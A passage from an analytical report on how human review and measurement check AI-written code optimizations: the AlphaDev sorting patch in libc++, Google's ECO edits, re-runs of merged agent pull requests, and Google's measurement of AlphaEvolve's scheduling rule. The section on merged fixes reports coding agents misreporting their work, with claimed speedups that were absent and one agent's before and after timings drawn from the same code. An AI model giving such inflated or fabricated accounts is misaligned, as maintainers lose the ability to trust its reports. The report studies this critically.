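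O'Dwyer guessed that the problem was the test data, because the list was already in order. Gelmi found instead that the test never reached the new code, because it sorted pointers, which are memory addresses, and the new code handled only numbers. Gelmi extended the test to integers. A list of ten integers was long enough to reach the new code, because libc++ starts sorting any list of six to 30 items by putting the first three in order. At O'Dwyer's suggestion, Gelmi also added lists of exactly three, four and five items.

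This was careful work, but a later change undid part of it. The merged version uses the new routines only with a few of the library's own comparators. The counting comparator isn't one of them, so the extended test sorts its integers with the old routines and again never runs the new code. This does no harm, because the library's own comparators carry no data and take almost no time to copy. Still, a reader of the merged patch could easily conclude that the test exercises AlphaDev's routines.

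O'Dwyer remained uncomfortable with the large changes to the test and, on 21 February, suggested to Gelmi that the patch stay in "suspended animation" for a while. O'Dwyer thought the better reason to wait was that the maintainers would soon have to write a second sort function, `ranges::sort`, for a newer part of the C++ standard, and that it would be easier to do that first and improve the algorithm afterwards. Klauser answered that work on the second function would not begin for at least four to six months, and Gelmi asked to merge the patch first. O'Dwyer's argument was about the maintainers' workload and could have delayed even a correct, faster routine by half a year.

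### Where the new code would be slower

The longest part of the review was about which data types the new routines should handle. Gelmi had limited them to integers, and Klauser asked why, since decimal numbers seemed likely to benefit too. Gelmi explained that the speed depended on conditional moves, and that with larger items the compiler might generate extra copies instead. On 1 February, Gelmi extended the patch to all of C++'s built-in number types and added timings for decimal numbers.

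Klauser then proposed a wider rule that would admit any small item that is simple to copy, such as an `optional<int>`, which holds either an integer or nothing. Gelmi tried it. On Intel's Skylake processors the new code was about as fast as the old, but on Arm processors it was slower. O'Dwyer's reply to Gelmi quotes the Arm timings, each based on almost 100 runs per version:

| Items in the list | Old code (ns) | New code (ns) | Change |
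|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.02 | 4.01 | −0.36% |
| 3 | 5.33 | 5.46 | +2.42% |
| 4 | 5.39 | 6.17 | +14.45% |
| 5 | 6.47 | 7.35 | +13.54% |
| 16 | 10.2 | 10.8 | +5.74% |

A reviewer's question revealed a case where the AI's algorithm was worse than the code it replaced. Gelmi thought the compiler had not generated conditional moves for this data type, and the patch stayed limited to numbers.

O'Dwyer also counted about 13 reads or writes of items in the three-element step. These take little time when the items lie next to each other in memory, but C++ lets users sort more complicated structures, in which each access may take much longer. O'Dwyer therefore suggested using the new routines only for items in contiguous memory, and Gelmi adopted the restriction.

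O'Dwyer also kept asking for pointers to be included. Gelmi resisted because people who sort pointers often supply their own comparators. The branchless routine always makes three comparisons to sort three items. A routine with jumps can stop after two if the items are in order or in exactly reverse order. That is true of two of the six possible orders without ties, so it averages 2⅔ comparisons when all six are equally likely. If a custom comparator takes 100 nanoseconds per comparison, the extra third of a comparison adds about 33 nanoseconds, several times the delay from a mispredicted jump.

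On 24 February, O'Dwyer turned this into four test cases for Gelmi and asked which would run faster. The table's last two columns show which cases the patch covered at that point and after the merge.

| Items | Comparator | Expected effect of the new code | Patch in February | Merged patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integers | Plain less-than | Faster | New code | New code |
| Integers | Looks up and compares larger objects | Slower | New code | Old code |
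| Pointers | Plain less-than | Faster | Old code | Old code |
| Pointers | Compares the objects they point to | Slower | Old code | Old code |

The second row was the problem, because a user who sorted integers with an expensive comparator would have received a slower library. Gelmi agreed and was "pretty certain" that the new code would be slower in both cases with complicated comparators, but wrongly replied that the patch avoided both. O'Dwyer had said it would be interesting to measure these cases, but Gelmi explained the slowdown without giving any timings.

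On 23 March, Dionne asked Gelmi to confirm that the change would make sorting numbers take longer when the comparator was slow. Dionne wrote that the library should ideally use the new code only when comparisons were fast relative to jumps. Library code can't easily determine how slow a user's comparator is, but it can check whether the comparator is one of the library's own simple ones. Gelmi agreed on 31 March and restricted the patch to those.

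On 6 April, Dionne told Gelmi that the patch was "now a no-brainer", because the new code would run only with comparators known to benefit from it. Dionne asked Gelmi to make a few style changes to the tests and get the automatic tests passing. Gelmi made the changes the next day, and Klauser merged the patch on 8 April.

### Who reviewed the code and who timed it

The review site listed people's names or usernames but not their employers. Gelmi's google.com address appears in the record of the merge, and the usernames of Daniel Mankowitz and Andrea Michi, the AlphaDev paper's first two authors, appear there among the people who followed the patch. Dionne, Klauser and O'Dwyer did not say in their messages where they worked, so the record is not proof that they were independent of Google. They did not act like colleagues eager to help with a launch, though, since one of them wanted to postpone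 the patch for months and another made its authors drop some of the cases it covered.

Independent checks matter more for the timings. In a summary, Gelmi reported statistically significant gains on Skylake, AMD and Arm processors for random lists of one to 262,144 integers. Gelmi described the machines as "isolated", meaning that other programs did not disturb the measurements, but did not name who ran the benchmarks. These results came with the patch, and Gelmi later supplied timings for decimal numbers and `optional<int>`. The reviewers read the results critically, but their messages contain no timings of their own. Most likely, Gelmi's team did all the measuring and the maintainers trusted the numbers.

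The claimed gain for lists of one item should have been questioned, because such lists need no sorting and the patch changed only what happens with three or more items. Any real difference at that length must come from something else, such as where the compiler placed the code in memory. The `optional<int>` timings show a similar result. The new version was 0.36% faster on lists of one item, a hundredth of a nanosecond, and the difference was highly significant in the statistical test. With enough runs, even a trivial side effect of recompiling can be statistically significant. A gain of half a percent would therefore have meant little, but the slowdowns of about 14% are far too large to dismiss in this way.

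### Claims the review did not test

The review's strongest evidence was for correctness, which the maintainers can verify again whenever someone changes the code. The merged patch contains no test that would detect a loss of speed. Before approving it, Klauser told Gelmi that there seemed to be no way to force Clang, LLVM's C++ compiler, to generate conditional moves. A future version of Clang could translate the same lines into jumps, which would remove the speed gain even though the library would still sort correctly and pass all its tests.

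The reviewers discussed the cause of the speedup, and everyone attributed it to the absence of jumps. But all the timings compared the new routines with the old ones, which had jumps. Nobody compared AlphaDev's routines with branchless routines written by a person, so the results could not show whether the AI's particular sequence of instructions mattered. The reviewers did not mention the copy that AlphaDev saved in the three-element step in their comments. Outsiders later investigated the source of the speedup.

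The maintainers arguably checked generality better than a journal referee would have. They looked for users whom the change would hurt and excluded them from it, whereas a referee might have asked for more examples of success. During review, Gelmi's patch gained support for decimal numbers but lost it for complicated comparators and scattered data. The merged patch's summary still describes the routines as being for integers.

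None of the reviewers asked whether the routines were new or whether shorter or faster ones might exist, and Dionne's reasons for accepting the patch did not depend on the answers.

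## What review catches across thousands of AI-written changes

The libc++ maintainers found real problems in AlphaDev's patch, but one review can't show how often review works. Measuring that requires a record of what happened to many AI-written changes. Google has kept such a record for ECO (Engine for Code Optimization), which Lin and colleagues presented in July 2026 at OSDI, an operating systems conference.

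ECO searches Google's C++ code for familiar kinds of waste and has a language model remove them, often by changing only a few lines. It does not discover algorithms, but its record is still relevant to them because the code owner has much the same job in both cases, which is to judge an AI-written change whose only purpose is to save computing resources. ECO's edits are probably easier to judge, since a reviewer who has seen many unnecessary copies will recognize the next one, while a newly discovered algorithm may be unlike anything the reviewer has approved before.

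### How ECO checks an edit

The most detailed figures cover three kinds of edit. A Copy edit makes a program refer to an existing object instead of duplicating it. A Map edit removes repeated lookups in a table of keys and values. A Vector edit sets aside memory for a list in advance, so the program doesn't have to keep moving the list as it grows.

ECO builds the edited code and runs every test in Google's repository that the change could affect. If the build or a test fails, ECO tries to repair the edit and abandons it if the repair doesn't work. The language model then reviews its own edit against a checklist. For a Vector edit, one question is whether the program reserves the right amount of memory, and the model should answer "Yes" only if the exact size is known in advance. In one example, the code reserved space for the largest number of items that could arrive. The model called this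 a reasonable optimization whose benefit probably outweighed the extra memory, but answered "No" because the exact number was uncertain. The checklist therefore rejects some useful edits to save reviewers' time.

Edits that pass go to the code owners for review. If an edit causes a regression after it enters the code base, Google's monitoring tools automatically roll it back. Services pick up new code at different times, so ECO's team also compares the spread of each edit with changes in the affected programs' resource use.

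This last step matters because most tests do not measure speed. Lin and colleagues tried ECO's model on three small benchmarks, and on two of them the worst edits compiled but ran at 3% to 8% of the original speed.

### What became of 10,415 edits

The table shows the outcomes for all three kinds of edit. The number of reverts and the bottom two rows of shares are calculated from the paper's percentages.

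| Outcome | Copy | Map | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits generated | 4,959 | 1,421 | 4,035 |
| Rejected by automatic checks | 16% | 37% | 20% |
| Rejected by human reviewers | 36% | 47% | 23% |
| Submitted without feedback that had to be resolved | 40% | 5% | 41% |
| Submitted after discussion | 7% | 10% | 16% |
| Submitted and later reverted | 8 edits | 2 edits | 5 edits |
| Human rejections as a share of edits that passed the checks | 43% | 74% | 29% |
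| Reverts as a share of submitted edits | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

In all three categories, people rejected more edits than the automatic checks did. Review made the biggest difference for Map edits. If Google had submitted every Map edit that passed the checks, it would have submitted about four times as many as it did.

Copy and Vector edits are mostly local, but a Map edit often restructures a larger piece of code and depends on subtle rules of C++. One of the model's mistakes involved code like this, which records the smallest value seen for each key:

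```
if (!a.contains(k)) a[k] = v;
else                a[k] = min(v, a[k]);
```

Using the second assignment alone, which seems to need fewer lookups, can change the stored value. In C++, looking up a missing key with square brackets creates an entry, which for a number starts at zero. If the first value for a key is 7, the original code stores 7 and the shorter version stores 0. Only a test that adds a new key with a positive value can detect the difference.

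Not every human rejection was for such a mistake. Some reviewers turned down edits because of style or because they wanted the code left alone, and some were wrong. One rejected an edit that reserved space for exactly two items, although a later line in the same code checked that the list had exactly two. Lin and colleagues do not report how many rejections had each cause. The 43%, 74% and 29% are therefore upper limits on the share of edits passing the checks in which a reviewer caught a fault.

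Human experts also scored 960 of the model's edits to production code, separately from the normal review process. They gave 1 to an edit that was correct and improved performance, 0.5 to one that partly succeeded and 0 to a failure. The average score ranged from 0.34 to 0.53, depending on how the engineers had prompted the model. All these figures come from a fine-tuned version of Gemini Pro 1.0, which is several generations old. Current models would probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder for reviewers to spot.

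### A reviewer's costly suggestion

Review can also make a correct edit worse. One piece of Google's code kept a table of handlers, which are objects that carry out a particular task, and created a new handler only when the table had none for a given key. ECO produced a correct edit that removed a redundant lookup. The reviewer suggested using a C++ function called `try_emplace` instead, which adds an entry only if the key is missing. In simplified form, the original code and the reviewer's version were:

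```
// Original: creates a handler only for a new key
if (handlers.find(key) == handlers.end())
    handlers[key] = make_handler();

// Reviewer's version: creates a handler every time
handlers.try_emplace(key, make_handler());
```

The suggested change leaves the table with the same contents, but C++ evaluates `make_handler()` before `try_emplace` checks whether the key exists. The program therefore built a new handler on every call and usually threw it away. Processor use rose sharply, and Google had to revert the change.

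Both versions would have passed a test of the table's contents, and the reviewer evidently expected the second to be at least as good. Only measurement in production showed the difference. Lin and colleagues count the case among the reverts, so it is probably one of the two in the Map column, which would mean that a person caused half of the recorded Map reverts.

### Why a low revert rate can hide errors

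Across the three categories, Google reverted 15 of about 4,835 submitted edits, or 0.31%. This fits the paper's overall figure of under 0.5% for more than 6,400 submitted edits of all kinds. The higher rate for Map edits may be chance, since two reverts in 220 are compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to about 3%.

These rates describe the edits that were left after the checks and the reviewers had removed more than half of those generated, so they are weak evidence of how often the model was right. They are not error rates for the submitted edits either, because they leave out faults that nobody notices and faults that engineers notice but do not trace to the edit or think serious enough to undo. If every fault led to a revert, 0.31% of the submitted edits would be faulty. If one in ten did, the figure would be 3.1%, and if one in a hundred did, 31%.

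Google probably reverts nearly every edit that causes a large slowdown, because its monitoring is built to detect such slowdowns. It is likely to miss far more of the errors that occur only on rare inputs. An edit that was meant to save resources but doesn't may never be reverted, since it does no visible harm. Engineers can also fix a fault with another edit, which would not count as a revert.

ECO's team also chose its first edits carefully to win the engineers' trust. As the simple inefficiencies run out, the team has moved to more complicated changes, for which the search turns up more false leads. The low revert rate comes from small edits of well-understood kinds, so it is not a good estimate of the rate for newly discovered algorithms.

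### What happened when researchers ran merged fixes again

Researchers can estimate the hidden errors by testing changes that maintainers have already accepted. Qi, Li and colleagues did this for open-source projects in *Merged, Not Measured* (2026). They identified 1,262 performance fixes that six coding agents had proposed as pull requests, which maintainers can merge or close. Maintainers had merged 57% of the fixes they had decided on.

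The researchers rebuilt 30 merged fixes and timed the code before and after each one, with 12 runs of each version at three workload sizes. Eighteen fixes made the code at least 5% faster and met any speedup the agent had claimed. Three made it faster, but by less than claimed, and nine produced no significant gain or made it slower. In 14 of the 30, the new code behaved differently from the old on inputs that the projects' tests did not cover.

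Those 14 differences may not all be bugs. The proportions also may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers picked fixes they could rebuild and run without a network or database. But a maintainer had accepted every one of these fixes, and nearly a third lacked the promised improvement.

A fix to wavesurfer.js, a library for displaying audio in web pages, shows how this happens. An agent wrote 19 lines that were meant to store the frequencies of a sound so that the program would not recompute them whenever the user zoomed in. The project's owner merged the fix four minutes after opening it, without a comment. The new code checks whether it has already stored the data for the current sound, but it never fills in the field it uses for this check, so it recomputes the frequencies every time. Users still see the right picture and have little reason to complain.

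The measurements that agents attach to their fixes can't reliably replace a new test. Qi and colleagues also ran 23 rejected fixes that had come with a measurement, and only six achieved at least half of the claimed improvement. One agent had claimed that a function for removing duplicate paths would run two to seven times as fast, but with 1,000 paths it took two and a half times as long as before. Another agent's "before" and "after" timings came from the same version of the code. This test was rougher than the one for merged fixes, with three runs per version and workloads that an AI agent had mostly built, so comparing the two sets of results can't show how well maintainers choose which fixes to merge.

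### What maintainers base their decisions on

Qi and colleagues found that maintainers asked for better measurements in only 3% of the discussions of rejected fixes, and gave no reason for 61% of the rejections. Fixes that came with tests were no more likely to be accepted. The agent's history in the project predicted acceptance better. The acceptance rate rose from about a third to 70% as the agent's record of merged changes grew.

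Trusting a contributor who has done well before is reasonable when time is short, but it means later acceptances are not independent evidence. If a maintainer merges an agent's tenth fix because the first nine seemed fine, and nobody measured those nine, the ten merges may have involved very little checking.

Some merges involve no second person. With several agents, the developer who runs the agent opens the pull request and can often merge it too. Of 306 fixes that developers merged for their own agents, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those have no written comments. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025), an earlier study, found that agents' merged performance pull requests had waited a median of 0.03 hours (under two minutes), compared with 2.65 hours for those written by people. A developer may have read the agent's code before opening the request, but the public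 record doesn't show it.

People document their speedups little better than coding agents do. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (Peng, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,130 performance pull requests from agents with 1,130 from people. Maintainers merged 54.4% of the agents' requests and 73.3% of the human ones. Yet the two groups were almost equally likely to describe some kind of validation, and about half of those descriptions contained no performance figure. These shares imply that only about 42% of the requests in either group reported a figure. Agents relied less on benchmarks and more on reasoning from the code, but this difference had disappeared by the end of the study period in June 2026.

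The merge rate also depends on the task and on who submits the change. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that maintainers had accepted 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with the agent Claude Code, many of them for documentation, tests and tidying up code. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found that agents' performance changes were rejected more often than their other changes, though low-level optimizations were accepted comparatively often. AlphaDev's sorting code would count as a low-level optimization, but its reviewers asked far more questions than most of these agents had to answer.

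### How far tests and maintainers agree

Maintainers also care about things that tests cannot check, such as whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written patches. Most of the patches had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

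METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. With so few patches, the true figure could be from about 54% to 80%, but even at 80%, maintainers would reject one in five changes that their own projects had once accepted. The reviewers had no automatic test tools and were looking at old issues, which may have made them stricter. Most of their objections to the human patches were minor, since they judged about 85% of these patches to be at least 80% of the way to an acceptable change.

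After allowing for this inconsistency, METR estimated that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches were badly written, while others broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem. The agents had one attempt and, unlike human contributors, could not respond to comments. The newest models in the study were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, so the estimate is a poor guide to current models.

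Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI has pointed out that the tests in a pull request check one particular change and may fail a different solution that is just as good. Overly strict tests seem to have had little effect on METR's result. When its maintainers reviewed failing patches for 27 issues, they found an acceptable patch for only one of the issues.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a newer benchmark, is designed to measure directly whether a change deserves to be merged. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, including some performance optimizations. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as blocking, so a solution that fails any of those scores zero. When the benchmark came out in October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. It had scored 54.6% on the previous version, which had smaller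 tasks and fewer blocking criteria.

This standard is stricter than ordinary review. The developers spent over 40 hours on each task, and few maintainers could spend that long on a pull request. Cognition, which sells its own coding agent, reports that its audits often found subtle cases that the merged solutions did not handle, and that the benchmark's model answer now differs from the merged version in 80% of the tasks. In one task, an AI agent checking the material found a security vulnerability in a project's merged code, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers.

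## Measuring a scheduling rule across Google's data centers

The most important evidence for the scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found for Google's data centers is the gain measured after deployment, which was 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. A reviewer can often see from a code change that it removes a wasted step, but nobody can tell from reading a scheduling rule how many machines it will save, because that depends on which jobs arrive and which machines have room for them.

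### Borg and stranded resources

Borg is the software that chooses a machine for each job in Google's data centers. It runs hundreds of thousands of jobs on clusters of up to tens of thousands of machines each (Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues, 2015, *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*). When a job arrives, Borg first finds the machines that have enough free resources and meet any other fixed requirements. It then scores those machines and picks the best.

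A machine can run out of one resource while it still has plenty of another. If all its processors (CPUs) are taken, no new job can use its free memory, which engineers then call stranded. Avoiding this is a kind of bin packing, the problem of fitting items into as few containers as possible. Here the items are jobs, each with a CPU size and a memory size.

Suppose two machines each have 16 CPUs and 64 GB of memory, and four jobs arrive. Two need 8 CPUs and 8 GB each, and the other two need 8 CPUs and 56 GB each. If Borg puts one job of each kind on each machine, both machines are full. If it puts the two small-memory jobs together, they use all 16 CPUs and strand 48 GB of memory. The other machine then has room for only one of the large-memory jobs, and the last job has to wait. Borg must make each choice without knowing which jobs will come next.

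Google's engineers had worked on this problem for years before AlphaEvolve, so they had probably already made many of the easy improvements. Early versions of Borg spread jobs evenly, which left few machines with room for a large job, as *A Taxonomy of Schedulers* (2025) describes. Best fit packs jobs as tightly as possible, but it works badly when a job suddenly needs more than its owner predicted. Borg moved to a hybrid of these two approaches that tries to limit stranded resources. *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg* (2017), a blog post named after the paper it summarizes, reports that the hybrid packs jobs 5% more efficiently than best fit.

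### What the rule rewards

AlphaEvolve's rule works with two fractions:

*c* = CPU required / CPU free

*m* = memory required / memory free

It combines them into one number, and the machine with the highest score wins:

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

The table works this out for a job that needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB.

| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | *c* + *m* | *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* | Score |
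|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 CPUs, 32 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 5 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 3.51 | −4.56 |
| 40 CPUs, 160 GB | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 | −2.2 |

The sum of the two ratios in the formula measures how evenly the job would use a machine's free CPU and memory. It equals 2 when the job would take equal shares of both, and it grows without limit as the shares diverge. On the machine with 5 free CPUs, the job would leave 1 CPU and 48 GB, which few other jobs could use, so the rule ranks that machine last. The same scoring prevents the bad pairing in the earlier example with four jobs. Once one machine holds a small-memory job and the other holds a large-memory job, the next small-memory job scores −8.29 on the first machine and −4 on the second.

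The sum *c* + *m* lies between 0 and 2 for any machine that can take the job, and it shrinks as the machine has more to spare. Between two equally balanced machines, the rule therefore chooses the emptier one, which is closer to Borg's early spreading than to best fit. It can also choose an emptier machine that is somewhat less balanced. For example, the job would take twice as large a share of the free CPUs as of the free memory on a machine with 40 CPUs and 320 GB free, but that machine scores −2.65 and beats the one with 8 CPUs and 32 GB.

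Novikov and colleagues valued the rule partly because engineers can read it, but the published code uses misleading names. It calls the two fractions `cpu_residual` and `mem_residual`. A residual is normally what is left over, but these fractions are the shares the job would use up. If the formula did use leftovers, the machine with 40 free CPUs would score −3.8, and the rule would choose the one with 8, which would still score −3. An engineer who relied on the names would expect the rule to pack jobs tightly, but it spreads them out.

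The formula also ignores disk space, the machine's total size and how long the job is likely to run.

### A valid placement can still waste capacity

The rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable, so a bad score cannot put a job on a machine that is unable to run it. Novikov and colleagues call the rule's decisions "effectively correct by construction". If someone accidentally dropped the rule's minus sign, every job Borg placed would still run, but on the machine that should have ranked last.

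The guarantee does not cover waste. Suppose one machine has 4 CPUs and 16 GB free, and another has 40 CPUs and 160 GB free. The job from the table would fill the smaller space exactly and strand nothing. But an exact fit scores −4, the worst possible score for a balanced machine, so the rule puts the job in the larger space, which scores −2.2. If a job that needs 40 CPUs and 160 GB arrives next, it won't fit on either machine, even though the two together have exactly that much free. Best fit would have placed both jobs.

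The rule could still be a good one for Google despite this example, because jobs that need a whole machine may be rare and Borg also considers other objectives. Ling, Worah and colleagues (2024), in *LAVA*, explain that when Borg places cloud customers' virtual machines, it applies its criteria in order of importance, using each only to break ties left by the ones before it. Packing is near the end of the list. If AlphaEvolve's rule is ranked similarly, it affects fewer placements than the formula alone would suggest. Whether it recovers more capacity than it wastes depends on the actual mix of jobs, so Google had to measure it.

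### How Google arrived at 0.7%

AlphaEvolve started its search from the rule Google was using at the time. It scored candidates in a simulator fed with historical snapshots, and the best candidate beat the production rule in the held-out test on recent workloads. But that test presumably ran in the same simulator, so it could not show where the simulator differs from a real data center.

Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after the fleet-wide rollout confirmed the simulator's results, and that the rule continuously recovers an average of 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources. Google Cloud later repeated the figure, apparently without measuring it again.

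The white paper leaves out much of what a reader would need to judge the 0.7% figure. It does not explain whether the figure refers to CPUs, memory or some combination, or how Google compared the two rules. It gives no error range and does not show how the gain varied over time or between data centers. It also omits the old rule's formula and the gain the simulator predicted.

People outside Google can't tell how good the baseline was without seeing the old rule. AlphaEvolve may have found an improvement that engineers would have missed, or it may have corrected a weakness that they could have fixed quickly. Without a breakdown by data center, they also can't tell whether the rule made some data centers worse. If nine out of ten equally large data centers gained 1% and the tenth lost 2%, the average would still be a 0.7% gain.

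The word "continuously" is also hard to check. Once Google had moved the whole fleet to the new rule, it had no machines on the old one for comparison, unless it kept some back without saying so. Without such machines, any later estimate must rely on records from before the change or on a simulation of what the old rule would have done.

### Before-and-after comparisons and random splits

A scheduling rule changes only how much usable capacity is left over, not the resources that any program uses, so Google has to estimate how much capacity the old rule would have left. ECO's team, by contrast, can look for savings in the programs that an edit changes.

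The simplest way to measure the rule's effect is to compare the fleet before and after the change. Suppose that 10% of capacity was stranded in the month before and 9.3% in the month after. The new rule may have recovered those 0.7 percentage points, but Google may also have installed machines with a better mix of CPU and memory that month, or a large customer's jobs may have happened to fit together well. A before-and-after comparison attributes the whole difference to the rule.

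In a randomized comparison, Google would draw lots to decide which clusters get the new rule, and it would run both rules at the same time. A company-wide change in demand would then affect both groups, and only chance could make one group of clusters easier to pack than the other. Statisticians can calculate how large such chance differences are likely to be. If *n* clusters use each rule, and the stranded share varies between clusters with a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

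*s*√(2/*n*)

Suppose *s* is 2 percentage points and 50 clusters use each rule. The standard error is then 0.4 points, and a measured gain of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.5, so the true gain could be zero. Google could get a much narrower interval by combining the two designs and comparing how much each cluster changed from its earlier level. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error falls to 0.1 and the interval runs from 0.5 to 0.9.

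Splitting the machines inside one cluster is easier than comparing whole clusters, but the two halves can affect each other. In a cluster where 20% of the machines are empty, for example, a new rule on half of the machines might push jobs to the other half, leaving 25% empty on its own side and 15% on the other. The comparison would show a gain of 10 percentage points, although the cluster as a whole had gained nothing. Whole clusters interfere with each other much less, but there are fewer of them, so the estimate is less precise.

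### What Google published about NILAS

Google has described another change to Borg, called NILAS (Non-Invasive Lifetime Aware Scheduling), in much more detail. People designed this algorithm, but it relies on a machine-learning model that predicts how long each virtual machine will run. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that a cloud customer can rent, and many can share one physical machine, or host.

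NILAS tries to place a new virtual machine on a host where another one will run at least as long, so that the new one does not delay the host becoming empty. Google can give an empty host to a customer who needs a whole machine, update its software without disturbing anyone, or put it in low-power mode. The model that predicts lifetimes revises its predictions as time passes. In one example from Ling and colleagues, a virtual machine has an expected lifetime of 0.2 days when it starts. If it is still running after a day, its expected remaining lifetime is four days.

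Ling and colleagues first replayed seven weeks of production records from 24 pools (groups of similar hosts) in a simulator. NILAS raised the share of empty hosts by 6.1 percentage points on average. They also compared the simulator with real operation and found that its figures for processor use were accurate to within 1.59% on average. Novikov and colleagues published no such check for AlphaEvolve's simulator, though it may be just as accurate.

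NILAS then went through pilots in five pools. C2 and E2 in the table are two product lines of virtual machines.

| Pilot | Comparison | Change in share of empty hosts (percentage points) | Statistical uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2, wave 1 | Half of the pool's hosts against the other half | +2.3 | p = 0.01 |
| C2, wave 2, first pool | Half against half | +2.7 | p < 0.01 |
| C2, wave 2, second pool | Half against half | +9.2 | p < 0.01 |
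| C2, wave 3 | Whole pool, before and after | +4.9 | 95% interval 0.54 to 9.2 |
| E2, wave 1 | Whole pool, before and after | +6.1 | 95% interval 1.9 to 10.0 |

In the three split pools, both versions ran at the same time, so a general change in demand cannot explain the difference. The p-values give the probability of a difference at least this large if NILAS had no effect. Ling and colleagues do not say that they assigned the hosts at random. The halves also shared a pool, so a gain in one half could have come from a loss in the other.

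The researchers ran the whole-pool pilots partly to check for such distortion. Because these pilots compared each pool before and after the launch, the researchers used a statistical model fitted to the pool's earlier behavior to predict what would have happened without NILAS, then compared that prediction with the actual outcome. The gains were similar in size to those in the split pools, so interference is unlikely to explain the whole effect. The intervals are wide, though, and in the C2 pool the true gain could be anything from half a point to more than nine.

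Google also used the whole-pool pilot in C2 to estimate stranded resources, which it could not measure accurately for half a pool. Stranded CPU fell by an estimated 3% (interval 0.49% to 5.5%) and stranded memory by 2% (interval 0.23% to 3.8%). The paper isn't clear about whether these are percentages of the pool's capacity or of the amount previously stranded. If a tenth of the pool's CPU was stranded, a 3% reduction in that amount would be only 0.3% of the pool's CPU capacity.

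Even these production figures depend partly on simulation. Google simulates adding a representative mix of virtual machines to the pool until no more fit, and counts whatever resources remain free as stranded. The result therefore depends on which mix the engineers consider representative. If Google calculated AlphaEvolve's 0.7% in a similar way, the measurements that "confirmed" the simulator may have shared some of its assumptions.

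The engineers also recorded how often the lifetime prediction decided a placement. This and other monitoring helped them confirm that the system was working as intended. In one early deployment, they found that Borg was calling the model incorrectly.

After the pilots, Google deployed NILAS across the fleet for one product line and saw 4 percentage points more empty hosts. The best pilot pool had gained more than twice as much, so announcing that result alone would have badly overstated the fleet-wide gain. In *Solving virtual machine puzzles*, Worah and Maas (2025) write that each extra point typically saves 1% of a cluster's capacity. The original paper makes the weaker claim that a point can save this much if Google switches the empty hosts off or puts them to other use.

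The NILAS results give a rough idea of how hard a 0.7% gain is to detect. The whole-pool pilot in C2 had a margin of error of about 4.3 points. If recovered capacity is equally hard to measure, Google would have to average about 150 independent pools to reduce the margin to 0.35 points, half of the reported gain. Google probably has enough machines to do this, so the 0.7% figure is plausible, but measuring it would require a careful comparison across much of the fleet.

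NILAS and AlphaEvolve's rule both changed how Borg fills machines. NILAS entered production in early 2024, and AlphaEvolve's rule was in use by that spring. A simple before-and-after comparison over those months could have credited one with part of the other's gain, which is another reason to want details of the measurement.

The evaluation of NILAS still came from Google, and Ling and colleagues withheld the absolute numbers for competitive reasons. But the evaluation includes enough information for other engineers to argue about the design and the size of the effect, which they can't do for the 0.7% figure.

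### Tests that outsiders could run

No outside researchers appear to have published a test of AlphaEvolve's rule on public cluster records, although the formula is short and easy to copy. Shen, Huang and Dong (2026), in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, surveyed the use of language models to manage computing clusters. They found that most of the evidence came from simulation and that AlphaEvolve was the only system reported to be deployed in production.

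Google has released records of the jobs on some of its clusters from 2011 and from May 2019, which *Enhancing Cluster Scheduling in HPC* (2025) used for simulations. A researcher could replay the 2019 jobs under AlphaEvolve's rule and under best fit, and compare how much capacity is stranded under each. If less were stranded under AlphaEvolve's rule, that would be evidence of generality, because the jobs are about five years older than the deployment. The 0.7% figure could still be right if best fit did better, because Novikov and colleagues describe the rule as tailored to Google's workloads and capacity, which have changed since 2019, and outsiders don't know the old rule or Borg's other criteria.

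Researchers have already run comparisons like this on data from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. *Evaluation of Dynamic Vector Bin Packing for Virtual Machine Placement* (2026) tested many packing algorithms and found that it helps to open an empty machine only when no machine already in use has room. AlphaEvolve's formula will often do the opposite, because it favors emptier machines. The goal in the Azure study was to minimize the total time that machines are in use rather than to reduce stranded resources, so the result does not refute Google's. But it suggests that AlphaEvolve's formula could do poorly for an operator who wants to switch idle machines off.

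Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*, tested other rules written by language models and found that a rule can do well on average and still lose in some cases. In one task, the rules decided which requests to admit to a processor with limited room. When the search rewarded average gain, the rules beat first-come, first-served by about 30% on average but did worse on 7.5% of the request streams. The rules turned away low-value requests to save room for better ones, which never came on short streams.

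The researchers then changed the search to run each candidate and the old rule on the same streams and score the candidate by its average result in the 5% of cases where it compared worst with the old rule. The average gain fell to 12%, but fewer than one stream in 10,000 got worse. On Azure virtual machine records, the same method produced packing rules that needed on average 8.5% fewer machines than tight packing and were not worse on any workload tested. An AI-written packing rule can therefore improve consistently on at least a simple baseline.

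Google could publish a similar comparison from its own snapshots without revealing how many machines it owns, by reporting only the share of clusters where the new rule did worse than the old one and how much worse it did. Karimi and colleagues caution that their guarantees hold only for the mix of workloads they tested and that a new mix needs a new test. Google's mix of jobs has probably changed a lot since it adopted the rule in 2024, so the 0.7% it reported in May 2025 may not describe the fleet today.

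## Timing AI-written kernels, compiler rules and circuits on real hardware

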